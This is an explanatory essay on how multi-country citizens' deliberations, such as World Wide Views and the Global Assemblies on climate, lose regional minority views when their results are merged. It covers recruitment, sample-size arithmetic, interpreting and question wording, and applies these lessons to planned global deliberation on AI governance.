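# Combining regional deliberations into global AI policy while keeping dissent on record

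## What it means to combine regional deliberations

Public bodies, research institutes and technology companies sometimes organise the same structured public discussion in many countries and merge the results into one message for governments or developers. Merging can hide what people in a region think. In June 2015, about 10,000 people in 76 countries spent a day discussing climate policy, and only 21% wanted a country's past emissions to determine how much it should do now. But that was the most popular answer in several countries, including Uganda, Iran, Brazil, Cape Verde and Mozambique, according to the organisers' results report, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015). The organisers advised negotiators to set national duties by economic capability and by current or future emissions.

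### Basic terms

A deliberation is a structured discussion in which participants receive information, hear one another's reasons and then give a judgment. In *Global citizen deliberation*, Chhetri, Ghimire and colleagues (2020) list four recurring elements in the literature: organisers convene a demographically representative group, inform its members beforehand, give everyone the chance to speak while encouraging them to listen, and report the outcome to policymakers. A citizens' assembly is a deliberation whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble a population. The 2015 World Wide Views consultation was a deliberation but not an assembly in this sense, because local organisers picked a mix of participants from those who applied.

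A site is one place or national group where a multi-country deliberation happens. In October 2024, for example, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 900 people at five sites (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey) to discuss AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The organisers recruited each country's sample separately, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes the event as "five independent deliberations".

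Aggregation is any step that turns the results of several sites into one result. Counting votes is the obvious form, but picking a dozen findings out of several hundred figures and writing a summary are also aggregation. The written form is called a synthesis. Flattening occurs when a regional minority position disappears between the discussion and the published global result. The position may be common in one region but rare in the whole, or it may be a minority view within the region itself.

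An opinion poll records the views people already hold, whereas participants in a deliberation learn about and discuss an issue before they answer. World Wide Views participants received a booklet two weeks ahead, watched videos and talked at small tables before each vote. The organisers believe this shows policymakers how people would receive a policy once they understood the rationale for it. Combining results into a global average hides differences between countries, even in a poll. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, the global average for trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly is 54%, but the figure is 31% in the United States and 81% in Singapore. For a poll, a table of results by country fully restores those differences. For a deliberation, such a table would still omit the reasons participants gave, which cannot be averaged.

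The difference between a deliberation and a negotiation between states matters more for dissent. Diplomats speak under instructions and can refuse to sign, so other governments have to deal with their objections. Participants in a deliberation speak for themselves and have no veto. The World Wide Views organisers expected participants to speak as "world citizens", thinking about global rather than local issues, but Chhetri and colleagues found that their views stayed tied to national circumstances. If ninety people in a meeting hall dislike a global finding, they may first learn of it when it is published, so any protection for their view has to come from the procedure.

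### From recruitment to uptake

A deliberation goes through several steps between the first invitation and the final decision, often run by different people. Organisers choose sites and recruit participants, then write the questions. Participants discuss and vote. Someone adds up the votes, selects the statements or findings worth reporting, drafts a summary and decides how much disagreement to record in it. The organisers then deliver the result. In the last step, called uptake, a government, international body or company may or may not act on it. A view left out at an early step is rarely restored later.

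Views are lost most completely at recruitment, because they leave no trace in the results. Some of the 2015 organisers recruited from a small area to save money, and participants had to put themselves forward. If people in a remote province hold a distinct view and none of them attends, the country's figures will be the same as if the view did not exist.

In 2015 every site voted on the same 34 questions with the same ready-made answers, so a position that matched none of the answers could not appear in the global count. Chhetri and colleagues cite critics who object that experts had framed the debate in advance, and themselves recommend more open-ended questions. The choice of question also affects how much agreement organisers find. In vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, an online exercise on AI governance by a Taiwanese civic-technology community, 307 of 389 statements in the global agenda-setting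 round won the agreement of at least 70% of participants. When a youth group posed 51 statements about regional and cultural variation in AI, two reached that level. The participants and statements were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but organisers who ask only for shared priorities are likely to find them.

A pooled result is a percentage or average computed over all participants as if they formed one group. It can hide disagreement, as the 2015 question on carbon taxes shows. The day after the vote, the news report *Global citizens 'very concerned' about climate* (2015) put support for a carbon tax at less than half of participants. Shankleman's *90 per cent of world supports carbon tax to tackle climate change* covered the same vote, but the figure in its headline was almost double. The ballot offered three ways of saying yes: a tax for all countries, a tax for all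 that rises for countries failing to cut their emissions, and a tax graduated by level of development. Together the three drew 88%, and the lower figure presumably counts only one of them. Adding them up is legitimate, but the total hides the disagreement over who should pay, which rich and poor countries have argued about for decades.

Averages over large blocs can also hide differences between countries. The organisers found "only minor differences" between continents and between developed and developing countries, and the gap between developed and developing countries averaged 4.2 percentage points across the questions. Yet 95% of participants in the United States and in Brazil said their own country should cut emissions even if others do not, compared with 57% in China. When Chhetri and colleagues reanalysed nine of the questions for 25 countries, country and country group were more strongly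 related to people's views than any other variable, including age and gender. Both findings can be right, because opposing differences between countries in a bloc may cancel out in the average. However, statistically significant differences in the reanalysis are not necessarily large, and meetings averaged 89 self-selected people, so a national percentage describes the participants better than it describes the nation.

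Arguments are lost mostly when the results are written up. A workshop in Copenhagen identified twelve key findings from the 2015 vote, and an editorial group refined them. One finding was that "the 'North-South' gap is closing", but the figures beneath it come from a single day's vote and can show only that the gap was small. The editors also wrote that a relative majority in China favoured ending all exploration for fossil fuels, though their chart shows that 27% of Chinese participants chose that answer and 35% gave no opinion. The editors preserved participants' reasons less well than their votes. They printed a remark by a student in Niger, "We are not polluting, we are poor and vulnerable," as a quotation alongside the photographs, but the finding on national duties includes no participant's reason for choosing past emissions.

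Organisers cannot control the last loss. In *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta sums up the five-country forum by writing that the results "broadly suggest" that "the public in these regions" supports a vision for personalised AI. Meta does mention that participants had views on appropriate limits, but because that sentence treats five separate deliberations as one public, a reader cannot tell from it whether Nigerians and Turks wanted the same limits.

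### Three kinds of dissent

Suppose ten sites of 100 people each vote on a proposal, and 100 of the 1,000 participants reject it. The pooled result is 10% against in two very different situations: when ten people object at each site, and when 82 object at one site and two at each of the other nine.

When a whole site differs from the rest, the remedy is to publish results site by site and name the exception next to the global figure. Weighting, which means deciding how much each participant, site or region counts in the total, helps only a little. Counting the dissenting site twice would raise the opposition from 10% to about 17%. In a real case, the 2015 question on new fossil fuel exploration, 23% worldwide wanted exploration to continue, against about 40% in Russia and in Iran, where it was the leading answer. The organisers reported this in the text and in a chart.

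Local organisers have to report their site's minority view, with its numbers and reasons, along with the majority view. In Kuwait, 48% of participants wanted to stop all exploration and 35% wanted it to continue. If the local team reports only that Kuwait favours stopping, no method of global aggregation can recover the views of the 35%. Recording a whole site as dissenting can make this problem worse. One in five Iranian participants wanted to stop all exploration, which was the most common answer worldwide, but a summary that records Iran as the exception will hide them.

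The third case is a small group spread over many sites. About one participant in ten opposed any carbon tax, and this share differed little between groups of countries. The position isn't regional, so the group looks as negligible in each row of a country breakdown as it does in the total. Organisers have to find these objectors by their answers rather than by where they live. Organisers also have to give them a way to write down their reasons together, because objectors in different countries will probably never have met.

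### The case for a single message, and against it

Organisers have good reasons to want a single message. The designers of World Wide Views needed results that were comparable across countries and easy to communicate to policymakers, so they used identical questions everywhere. They argued that experts, industries and campaign groups already have ways to influence climate negotiations, while ordinary citizens have almost none. Policymakers also have limited attention. An earlier round in 2009 had no official connection to the Copenhagen climate summit and, according to Chhetri and colleagues, became one of many voices competing for policymakers' notice. Few negotiators would read a separate report from each of the 97 debates held in 2015.

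Uniformity also helps dissenters to some extent. Readers can see where Ugandans and Danes disagreed only because both answered the same question. Some agreement is also real. In 2015, 97% of participants were concerned about the effects of climate change, and a summary that gave the other 3% equal space would mislead readers too.

The objection is that a global message that leaves out disagreements misinforms the people it is meant to help. A negotiator who has read that citizens see past emissions as the least relevant basis for national duties is badly prepared for a conversation in Brazil, where the result was different. The 2015 editors went further and took the small gap between North and South as a signal to focus less on "special and national interests". Participants who had put past emissions first might well have contested that political recommendation. National governments also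 carry out climate policy, so many recipients need the national result more than the global one.

Legitimacy is the other concern. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* defends deliberation on the grounds that people affected by a policy are entitled to voice their views on its content and to learn the reasons for it. Participants whose view was dropped from the summary have a fair complaint about the first entitlement. It is harder to say whether they would then reject the result, and the 2015 figures don't test this.

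The two sides are less opposed than they look. Comparability is a strong reason to use common questions and a short headline, but a weak reason to leave the exceptions out of that headline, since naming five countries takes half a sentence. The World Wide Views organisers published every country's results online and offered the raw data for download, so the dissent was on record, but a few pages or clicks away from the part a busy official was likely to read.

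### Why AI policy raises the question now

Governments are building new international forums on AI, and campaigners want public deliberation to feed into them. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). On the same day, researchers at the University of Sheffield and three partner organisations published a proposal for a "citizens' track" to connect community assemblies around the world to global decision-making (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week*, 2026). In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies argues that without such participation AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash, and sees the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as another opportunity. By September 2026 the campaign behind the proposal, the Citizens'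 Track on AI, was designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

If many local assemblies take place, someone will have to combine their results. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study based on interviews and workshops in 2024, listed how to aggregate findings among the design problems to settle. Some published figures on AI already pool answers across countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on seven rounds of online dialogue with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, opens its section on trust with the finding that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Those representatives differ between countries, so the same answer may reflect trust in chatbots in one place and distrust of politicians in another. The project leaves the regional breakdowns to its full report.

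## Choosing the sites, the participants and the structure

The structure of the meetings determines who can hear whom. Organisers have tried three structures, and each loses dissent at a different point.

| Structure | Who hears whom | Where dissent can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel national meetings with one script (World Wide Views) | Participants hear people from their own country but no arguments from abroad | Between the site and the global result, because only votes on ready-made answers are comparable |
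| One worldwide sample meeting online (the Global Assemblies of 2021 and 2026) | People from different countries talk in small groups, mostly through interpreters | At recruitment, because most countries have one member or none, and in conversation, through interpreting and politeness |
| Local assemblies feeding a global one (community assemblies) | Neighbours hear one another, and the global assembly gets a written result at most | When someone merges or summarises the local results |

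### World Wide Views: the same meeting in every country

The Danish Board of Technology designed World Wide Views for the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. It wanted a method that any country could use, whatever its income or level of schooling. About 4,000 people in 38 countries took part on 26 September 2009, roughly 100 per country. *Communities of fate and the challenges of international public participation* (Einsiedel, 2013) describes the same cycle of video, table discussion and vote as in 2015, repeated for four themes.

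A round on biodiversity in September 2012 drew more than 3,000 people in 25 countries. The 2015 round was the largest, with 97 meetings: 31 in Africa, 26 in Europe, 21 in Asia and Oceania and 19 in the Americas. Of its 34 questions, 29 were about policy and five asked participants to evaluate the event.

These countries had sites because a local organisation was willing to run one and someone paid for it, not because they were drawn by lot. The organisers preferred partners who had experience with public participation, were unbiased on climate and could cover at least part of the cost. In 2009 the economic downturn made it harder to raise money for partners in developing countries. The Danish Board of Technology Foundation reports that in 2015 the French environment ministry supported 61 countries financially and French embassies helped to select local organisers. The choice of sites therefore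 partly reflects French diplomacy. Each site also aimed for about 100 people, whether in Saint Lucia or India, so small countries had far more participants per head than a worldwide lottery would give them.

Recruitment within countries varied. The German environment ministry, the BMUV, reports that just over 70 randomly selected people met in Berlin in 2015. In Canada in 2009, Einsiedel's team bought a list of 5,000 names that matched the census and wrote to 3,000 of them at random. About 300 people, or one in ten, expressed interest. The team picked 90 to reflect the census profile and the population of each province, and kept ten more places for Aboriginal participants, the usual Canadian term at the time for Indigenous people. Matching volunteers to the census corrects for traits that a census records, but not for an interest in climate policy.

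The common script left little room for local concerns. Einsiedel's team asked to add Canadian information to the background booklet and a Canadian session to the programme. The Danish Board refused, to keep the results comparable. The Canadians held the session anyway, at the end of a three-day meeting, and discussed the principles behind their government's negotiating position. Participants in Calgary thought their government was doing too little and did not want Canada's part in an agreement to depend on the United States. No other site had discussed those principles, so the answers could not be included in the global comparison. An Italian team also added a local session. By 2015 some partners were running national sessions, and some let participants write their own recommendations, but these went to national policymakers.

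### The Global Assemblies of 2021 and 2026

A worldwide lottery puts people from different countries into the same conversation. In 2021, civil-society groups organised the first assembly chosen this way, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, without a commission from any government or UN body. Its members were asked how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023), written by two of the organisers, describes the 2021 assembly as a prototype for a permanent institution.

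The lottery had two stages. In July 2021 an algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, weighted by population, with a cap so that the largest countries did not get too many. The organisers then looked near each point for a community host, a local organisation that would recruit candidates, translate the materials and provide an internet connection. The hosts put together a pool of 675 people. A second draw took one person per point, so that the 100 members resembled the world's population in gender, age, education and opinion on climate change.

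The members met online for 68 hours between October and December. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six people who were free at the same hours, so each member heard a few others at length and the rest only in plenary sessions. Notetakers wrote down what each group said, and editors collated the notes for the whole assembly. An argument could be lost at either step before members of other groups saw it.

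The 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate kept the lottery and the hosts but changed how places were allocated. Its organisers set maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, required at least 60 countries, and gave slightly more places to the countries most vulnerable to climate change, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. The 2021 draw had missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands. However, spreading 105 places across more than 60 countries leaves few countries with enough members to show any disagreement among their own people.

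The members met in 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. That makes 42 hours, compared with 68 in 2021. They worked in groups arranged by time zone, which spared people from meeting in the middle of the night but also affected who heard whom. Time zones run from north to south, so Europeans can easily share a group with Africans, but an Indonesian fisherman and an Indigenous leader from Colombia, both members, would hardly ever be in the same one. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* mentions "systems in place to share perspectives across groups", but these again depend on someone choosing what to pass on.

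The Global Citizens' Assembly's proposals were published as *22 Calls to Action*. Rich Wilson of the organising team wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that every call had at least 85% support. With 105 people voting, up to 15 could have withheld support from any call, and the pooled result does not show whether they came from one region. The organisers say they do not aim for forced consensus, but they also describe the outcome as consensus, and a reader who sees only that word will not think to check whether anyone withheld support.

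### What a sample of 100 can and cannot show

If a group makes up a share *p* of humanity, a single random draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of 1%, or about 80 million people, an assembly of 100 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including no members. The chance of including two or more is only 26%, so when the group is represented, it is often by one person with no fellow member to support them. An assembly would need 299 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 5%.

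Small countries are more likely to be left out of a random draw. Belgium and Cuba both had a member in 2021, but each has only about 0.15% of the world's population, so a purely random draw of 100 people would miss each of them 86% of the time.

Minorities within countries are the least visible. China and India had 18 members each in the 2021 assembly, but 38 other countries and territories had only one. The only Egyptian member could not represent both sides of an argument among Egyptians. A national meeting of 100 randomly chosen people is much more likely to include minority views. If 10% of the population holds a view, only about one in 38,000 such meetings would include nobody who holds it.

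A worldwide sample usually has too few members from each region for regional percentages to be very useful. Suppose a region has 20 members and 12 of them, or 60%, back a proposal. The usual 95% margin of error, in the worst case of an evenly split population, is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 22 percentage points. Support in the region could then be anywhere from 38% to 82%, so the result doesn't show whether most people there back the proposal. Halving the margin would take 80 members from that region alone.

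Twenty people can still show that an argument exists in a region and explain the reasons for it. One articulate objector may be enough for this, provided the organisers publish the objection as an argument rather than as the view of "5% of the region". The formulas also assume random draws from the whole population, and actual recruitment departed from that.

### Who got into the room, and in what language

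In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the 2021 assembly using surveys, observation, a sample of transcripts and 48 interviews. They concentrated on members from disadvantaged backgrounds and say that their findings do not describe everyone's experience. The lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but the report is still critical of the assembly.

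Recruitment of participants was less random than the lottery that chose the locations. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but some members were friends of their host or had worked with them in civil-society organisations. Pandemic rules prevented many hosts from knocking on doors, one in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite people at random to a political event. Even so, the result favoured people with connections to NGOs. People who distrust such organisations, and who may well also hold dissenting views on climate policy, had little chance of entering the pool.

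Members spoke at least 13 languages. The common language was English, and 64% of members needed an interpreter. One evaluator watched interpreters reduce long contributions to a single sentence, leaving out the stories and nuance. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that a man interpreting for a Hindi speaker "used to give a different opinion". Notetakers struggled to record discussions accurately because the interpreting was so uneven. Interpreters could therefore simplify a view before it was recorded, and nobody reading the notes would know. Several members who didn't speak English felt intimidated and found that English speakers dominated.

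Curato and colleagues suggest training interpreters to common standards and letting some small groups talk in a shared language, with interpretation for observers and the plenary. Same-language groups would preserve more of what people say, but they would also bring back some of the separation between regions that a worldwide assembly is meant to overcome.

Every member received $600, but taking part was much harder for some than for others. Some could join from the kitchen table a few minutes before the start, while others had to borrow a generator or travel to a town with electricity. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In South Asia, one woman's brother-in-law asked her husband why she came home so late. Evening sessions suit people with regular working days and safe streets. The evaluators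 recommend designing the next assembly around the members who find it hardest to take part, by treating power cuts as normal and asking people when they can meet. Otherwise, the people most likely to miss a session are those whose circumstances differ most from the organisers'.

### A varied membership with a narrow range of views

The members' backgrounds varied more than the arguments they made. At recruitment, 32% had answered "no" when asked whether climate change was a global crisis, close to the 33% in the organisers' benchmark survey. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial and no deep criticism of capitalism in the discussions they analysed. Adaptation to climate change got little attention compared with cutting emissions, and most contributions assumed that existing political and economic institutions could solve the problem.

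Many members told the evaluators that they had known too little about climate change to answer the recruitment question properly, and a person can want strong climate policies and still reject the word "crisis", so it would be wrong to conclude that 32 sceptics were silenced. Organisers who want a range of opinions need a recruitment question that people in every region understand in the same way, and people probably understood this one differently from region to region.

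The neglect of adaptation is harder to explain away. Adaptation matters most to poor and vulnerable countries, and about 85% of the members came from outside the rich world. An expert committee had chosen to focus on what could be done within five years and gave most of its attention to emissions. Views that were rare in the committee were also rare among the members. The evaluators conjecture that the committee's framing influenced the members, and this fits their other observations. Many members saw the assembly as a classroom, with facilitators as teachers, which would make them unlikely to contradict the material they were given. One member from Central Africa trusted only the experts and facilitators and would accept nothing from fellow members.

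Politeness also kept disagreement down. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal power plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. Mellier and Wilson report that 95% of members felt others respected what they said even when they disagreed, and that the share who understood others' concerns "very much" rose from 28% to 60%. People may feel respected and learn a lot about one another partly because they avoid the subjects on which they clash. At a national meeting this member would probably have mentioned the plant, but no Chinese participant would have heard about it. A facilitator can reduce the problem by collecting anonymous written objections before the group talks.

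### Reserved places and separate tables

Organisers can bring in enough people from a small group by oversampling, which means giving the group more places than its share of the population. In Calgary, ten places were for Aboriginal participants. Aboriginal people were about 4% of Canadians in the 2006 census, so a random draw would have produced around four Aboriginal participants, and sometimes only one or two. Ten people are enough for a table of their own, and most of them chose to sit together, with an Aboriginal facilitator. It matters that they chose this themselves, because a group that organisers seat apart against its will could object to being separated.

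A separate table lets members of a minority develop an argument among people who share their experience, without having to explain or defend the basics first, but other participants do not hear it. In World Wide Views the table also had no effect on the results the site reported, because its members voted individually on the same fixed questions as everyone else. They cast ten of roughly 4,000 votes worldwide. Reserved places also inflate the group's share of any pooled result unless weights correct for it.

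Canada had met a similar difficulty earlier, with the Romanow Commission, which its government set up in 2001 to consult citizens on the future of health care. *Inclusion and representation in democratic deliberation* examines the role of Aboriginal people in the commission. According to a summary in openDemocracy's *Canada's designs for Aboriginal participation*, some took part in the dialogues, but the outcomes did not fully reflect Aboriginal health issues. The study describes both benefits and drawbacks of separate spaces, and the Calgary case suggests a way to keep the benefits. The group could meet separately first and then send people to the mixed tables, and the organisers could publish its votes and reasons under its own heading.

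### Local assemblies or a global one

If worldwide assemblies are this difficult, organisers might do better to stay local, as Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue about AI in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, so the objection is to the global level, not to assemblies themselves. Their alternative, "AI localism", is for cities, regions and states to govern AI close to where people use it. They argue that people trust a process they can see and influence, and that communities differ in their values, for instance on the use of AI in health care. No global authority can enforce what a global assembly recommends.

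They also criticise the 2021 assembly's declaration, which consisted of seven broad statements, including that the Paris Agreement "is humanity's best chance". They find it hard to identify any concrete effect and would rather spend the money on local and regional assemblies, or on a series of national assemblies in the EU that all discuss the same question.

Mellier and Wilson start from the same fact, that nobody is in charge of global governance, and conclude that citizens should have a permanent global assembly. They concede that the 2021 assembly probably had little influence on institutions. But politicians at climate summits often blame inaction on voters, and an assembly with members from many countries could test that excuse. They also expect it to create solidarity between people whose interests conflict, which separate local meetings cannot do. The Global Assembly team, which organised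 the 2021 assembly, wrote in a summary of its report that the public sees such assemblies' recommendations as legitimate because a representative sample makes them. The recruitment problems and the sampling arithmetic weaken that claim for any single region.

The 2026 assembly has partly answered the complaint about vagueness. It called for at least three-quarters of farming subsidies to reward sustainable practice. Members also voted to phase down industrial animal production, and support for this shifted by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities. A global assembly can evidently produce specific demands. A stronger objection is that no authority has to respond to them, and better design would not change that.

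The choice is less clear for dissent than either side suggests. A local assembly is the best place for a regional minority position to develop, because people don't have to translate it or explain its context. But local assemblies don't produce a global message by themselves. Verhulst and Chwalisz want global governance to draw on "a mosaic of diverse perspectives" but don't explain who would combine them. The Global Assembly had this problem in 2021. Alongside its 100 members, some 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part in community assemblies, which anyone could organise with a toolkit and the same learning materials. Mellier and Wilson admit that the community assemblies still need a clear way to collate and analyse their results.

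In 2026 the organisers published four directions for action, on farming, cities, identity and health. Mehr Demokratie describes these as ideas that "emerged repeatedly" across the Global Assembly, the local assemblies, other participatory processes and expert review. Repetition is a sensible test for common priorities, but it excludes any position that only one local assembly took, however strongly its members held it. In a few more pages, the organisers could have listed the positions that came up only once, where each was raised and the reasons given for it.

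The plans for AI include all three structures. Davies's 2024 study for Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, offers five templates. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. Organisers could convene an independent global assembly on AI, hold a series of dialogues around the world, or use technology to run a "collective intelligence" process. They could also pay to have AI included in deliberations that others are already planning. *OpenGovHub discussion* (Davies, 2024) invited people in Washington to debate the five templates that September.

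Each template would put dissent at risk in a different way. A global assembly on AI would have the same problems with small samples and interpreting as the assemblies on climate, and with distributed dialogues, someone would have to merge the results. Citizens who review a summit's conclusions react to an agenda that governments have already set. Adding AI to existing deliberations is probably the cheapest option and would keep the discussion close to local concerns, but each host would probably ask about AI in its own way, so a reader might not be able to tell whether two regions disagreed or had discussed different things.

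## Writing questions that every region can answer

Asking everyone the same questions avoids that confusion, but whoever writes the questions then decides which disagreements can show up in the results.

### One ballot for 38 countries

The organisers of the first World Wide Views round asked participants everywhere the same 12 multiple-choice questions so that the results could be compared. They took the topics from the agenda of the Copenhagen summit, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *World Wide Views on Global Warming* (2009). Local organisers helped to develop the questions, and focus groups in different parts of the world tested them.

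Fixed questions can reveal regional disagreement if the answer options include the positions people hold. Worldwide, 91% of participants thought it urgent to reach a deal in Copenhagen, but only 51% in China did, and 29% there gave no opinion.

The Danish Board knew that ready-made answers would leave things out, so it added an open session at the end of the day in which each table wrote one recommendation in its own words and the whole meeting voted on the proposals. In that session, recommendations on climate finance from developing countries referred more strongly to rich countries' historical responsibility, and one from Cameroon was for countries to cut emissions "according to the damages they have caused". The Board noted the pattern in a comment on finance, but none of its nine headline recommendations was about past emissions.

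The Danish Board of Technology also reports that participants voiced climate scepticism and "much doubt" at the tables, and that these differences were "less dominant" when people voted. The votes alone can't show whether discussion changed the doubters' minds or the ballot gave them no option that suited them.

By 2015 the organisers relied even more on fixed answers. Their 2009 design principles said participants should write recommendations as well as vote. The list in the Danish Board of Technology Foundation's 2015 report leaves this out, and the open session had become optional. The number of policy questions had also grown from 12 to 29, with five to eight questions of all kinds in each session. A session lasts at most 90 minutes, according to *The World Wide Views Citizen Consultations*, a description of the method by the UN's climate body, the UNFCCC. That leaves at most 11 to 18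 minutes per question, including the video and the vote.

### The dispute over local content

The Danish Board turned down the Canadian team's requests for extra pages in the booklet and a session of its own. It could cite its manual, which stated that partners accepted common rules when they joined. The Canadians still held a 90-minute session, after the last common vote, and discussed four government principles: balancing the economy and the environment, a long-term focus on 2050, new technology, and a consensus in Copenhagen that included the United States.

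Participants in the session agreed that people would have to change their lifestyles, but they were divided over raising the price of fossil fuels. The common votes could not explain why, and the team had no time left to ask.

The two Canadian requests would have affected comparability differently. Participants would have read the extra pages before voting, which could have changed their answers, while a discussion after the last vote could not have changed them. The Board therefore had a good reason to refuse the pages but a much weaker one to refuse the discussion.

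Einsiedel later interviewed 12 project managers from other countries, nine of them developing countries. They agreed that World Wide Views was an exciting opportunity, but half found the strict uniformity contentious. One said that people in the facilitators' training felt they were being put in "a foreign strait-jacket" and worried that someone might misuse the material. Another described "a speaking culture" where ordinary people would not read a 40-page booklet. A manager who worked with poorer participants thought it impossible to get them to consider hundreds of years of history, because their concerns were local and extended only to the next season. Several others said that talking about local hurricanes, droughts or melting glaciers would have drawn people in.

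Three managers complained that the event gave too little attention to unequal responsibility for climate change. The topic was on the programme, and participants voted on how to share the effort, but one manager felt that the procedure did not adequately address countries' different "climate debts" and wanted more time for debate about who had caused the problem. Another proposed simultaneous events for groups with different vulnerabilities and carbon footprints, each with its own questions and time horizon. Such events would probably have produced more useful local results but prevented most comparisons between rich and poor countries.

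This evidence is limited because Einsiedel spoke to managers rather than participants, covered about a third of the countries, and was a party to the dispute, having directed the Canadian event. But the voting results support the complaint about missing reasons. The uniform procedure showed differences between places without collecting anything that would explain them. In Delhi, three in ten participants were "very concerned" about climate change, compared with 83% in Bangalore. In Canada, 44% wanted fast-growing economies such as China and India to have the same short-term targets as rich countries, compared with 28% in Australia.

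### Who defines the problem

Some critics object to the agenda as well as the answer options. *Public Participation and Climate Governance* (Blue, 2015) examines framing, the choice of what kind of problem an issue is and therefore what counts as a solution. Blue uses the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling's distinction between consultations that "close down" a debate and those that "open up" the debate. The first kind reduces many views to a clear recommendation within one frame, while the second compares several frames and reports dissent and ambiguity to policymakers.

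Blue counts World Wide Views among the events that close debate down, drawing on an earlier study with Jennifer Medlock. About half of the 2009 booklet covered the basics of climate science, taken from the UN's scientific panel on climate change, and the questions dealt mainly with controlling emissions through technology and markets. Blue and Medlock argue that this made participants consumers of scientific knowledge, who responded to a short list of policies they had not helped write. The design also assumed that reasonable people everywhere would see the threat the same way once Western scientific institutions had shown them how to look at it. A participant who saw climate change mainly as a question of land rights, for example, could have voted on every item without expressing that view.

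The organisers can reasonably reply that they wanted to influence a particular negotiation, and negotiators were discussing emission targets and finance. Participants could also raise other framings in the open session, and some did, as the recommendations on historical responsibility show. Some of the criticism also comes from people involved in the dispute, since Blue and Medlock had both worked on the Canadian event.

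Blue accepts that closing down can be useful, for example in giving policymakers clear messages, and objects mainly to treating an expert frame as neutral. The later *Scientism* (Blue, 2018) argues more generally that science should inform public issues but that experts should not have the implicit authority to define those issues. Organisers can meet part of this objection with little effort by publishing who wrote the questions, which alternatives they rejected and why. A consultation question about how companies should make AI agents safe assumes that companies will build them, so it needs an answer option for participants who would rather not have such agents.

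### What participants thought of the answers in 2015

*World Wide Views Initiative* (Goldschmidt and Scheel, 2016), a University of Stuttgart evaluation of the 2015 round, used questionnaires from 1,645 participants at 18 of the 97 sites. Most were satisfied, and 81% chose one of the top two answers on a seven-point scale for the statement that no problems had compromised the validity of the results. In written comments, 49 people disliked individual answer options, which they thought forced people into certain positions. One complained that the questions had "effectively determined the outcome". The 49 commenters were only 3% of all respondents, but others may have agreed without commenting.

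The evaluators also looked at the ballot, though not systematically. They found some items that combined two or more questions, and answer options that were not evenly balanced. Both faults make a vote hard to interpret. For example, someone who agrees with only half of a combined question has no accurate way to answer it.

Respondents were split on whether their country's results left out essential ideas from the discussions. About 32% agreed strongly that they did, choosing one of the top two answers, and almost exactly as many chose one of the bottom two. Site averages ranged from 3.25 to 5.81. The statement didn't cover which ideas were missing, so these figures can't show whether they were regional minority positions.

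Participants at one anonymised site gave the statement that no problems had compromised validity an average score of 1.97, against a world mean of 6.07. The other 17 sites all averaged between 6.05 and 6.45. Of the site's 70 participants, 21 gave written reasons. They objected to the closed answers as biased and patronising in 13 comments and criticised the videos in four.

A misunderstanding could have produced much of this score, which Goldschmidt and Scheel take at face value. The statement was negative, so anyone who overlooked the word "no", or received a translation without it, would have marked the wrong end of the scale. Reversing the world mean on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 8 − 6.07 = 1.93, almost exactly the site's score. The written complaints are too few to explain such a low average. Even if all 21 people who gave reasons had chosen the lowest mark, and the other 40 who answered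 had matched the world mean, the site would have averaged about 4.3. Its participants were also less likely than those at any other site to say that essential ideas were missing. The objections to the closed answers are genuine, but the size of the gap between the site and the world mean is doubtful.

### The same word in different languages

Answers from different regions can only be compared if people understand the question in roughly the same way. The word "safety" makes this difficult in questions about AI. English distinguishes safety, which often means protection from accidents, from security, which often means protection from attackers. Spanish *seguridad*, German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* can mean either. If organisers ask whether governments should put "AI safety" first, a participant in Manchester may think of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, while one in Bogotá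 thinks of hackers. If 80% say yes in both cities, the two groups may still want different laws, even though they appear to share a priority.

It is safer to spell out the meaning in every language, including English, for instance as "preventing AI systems from harming people by mistake". Looking for a better Spanish noun will not help much. Spelling out the meaning makes the question longer, and organisers who also want to ask about attackers need a second one.

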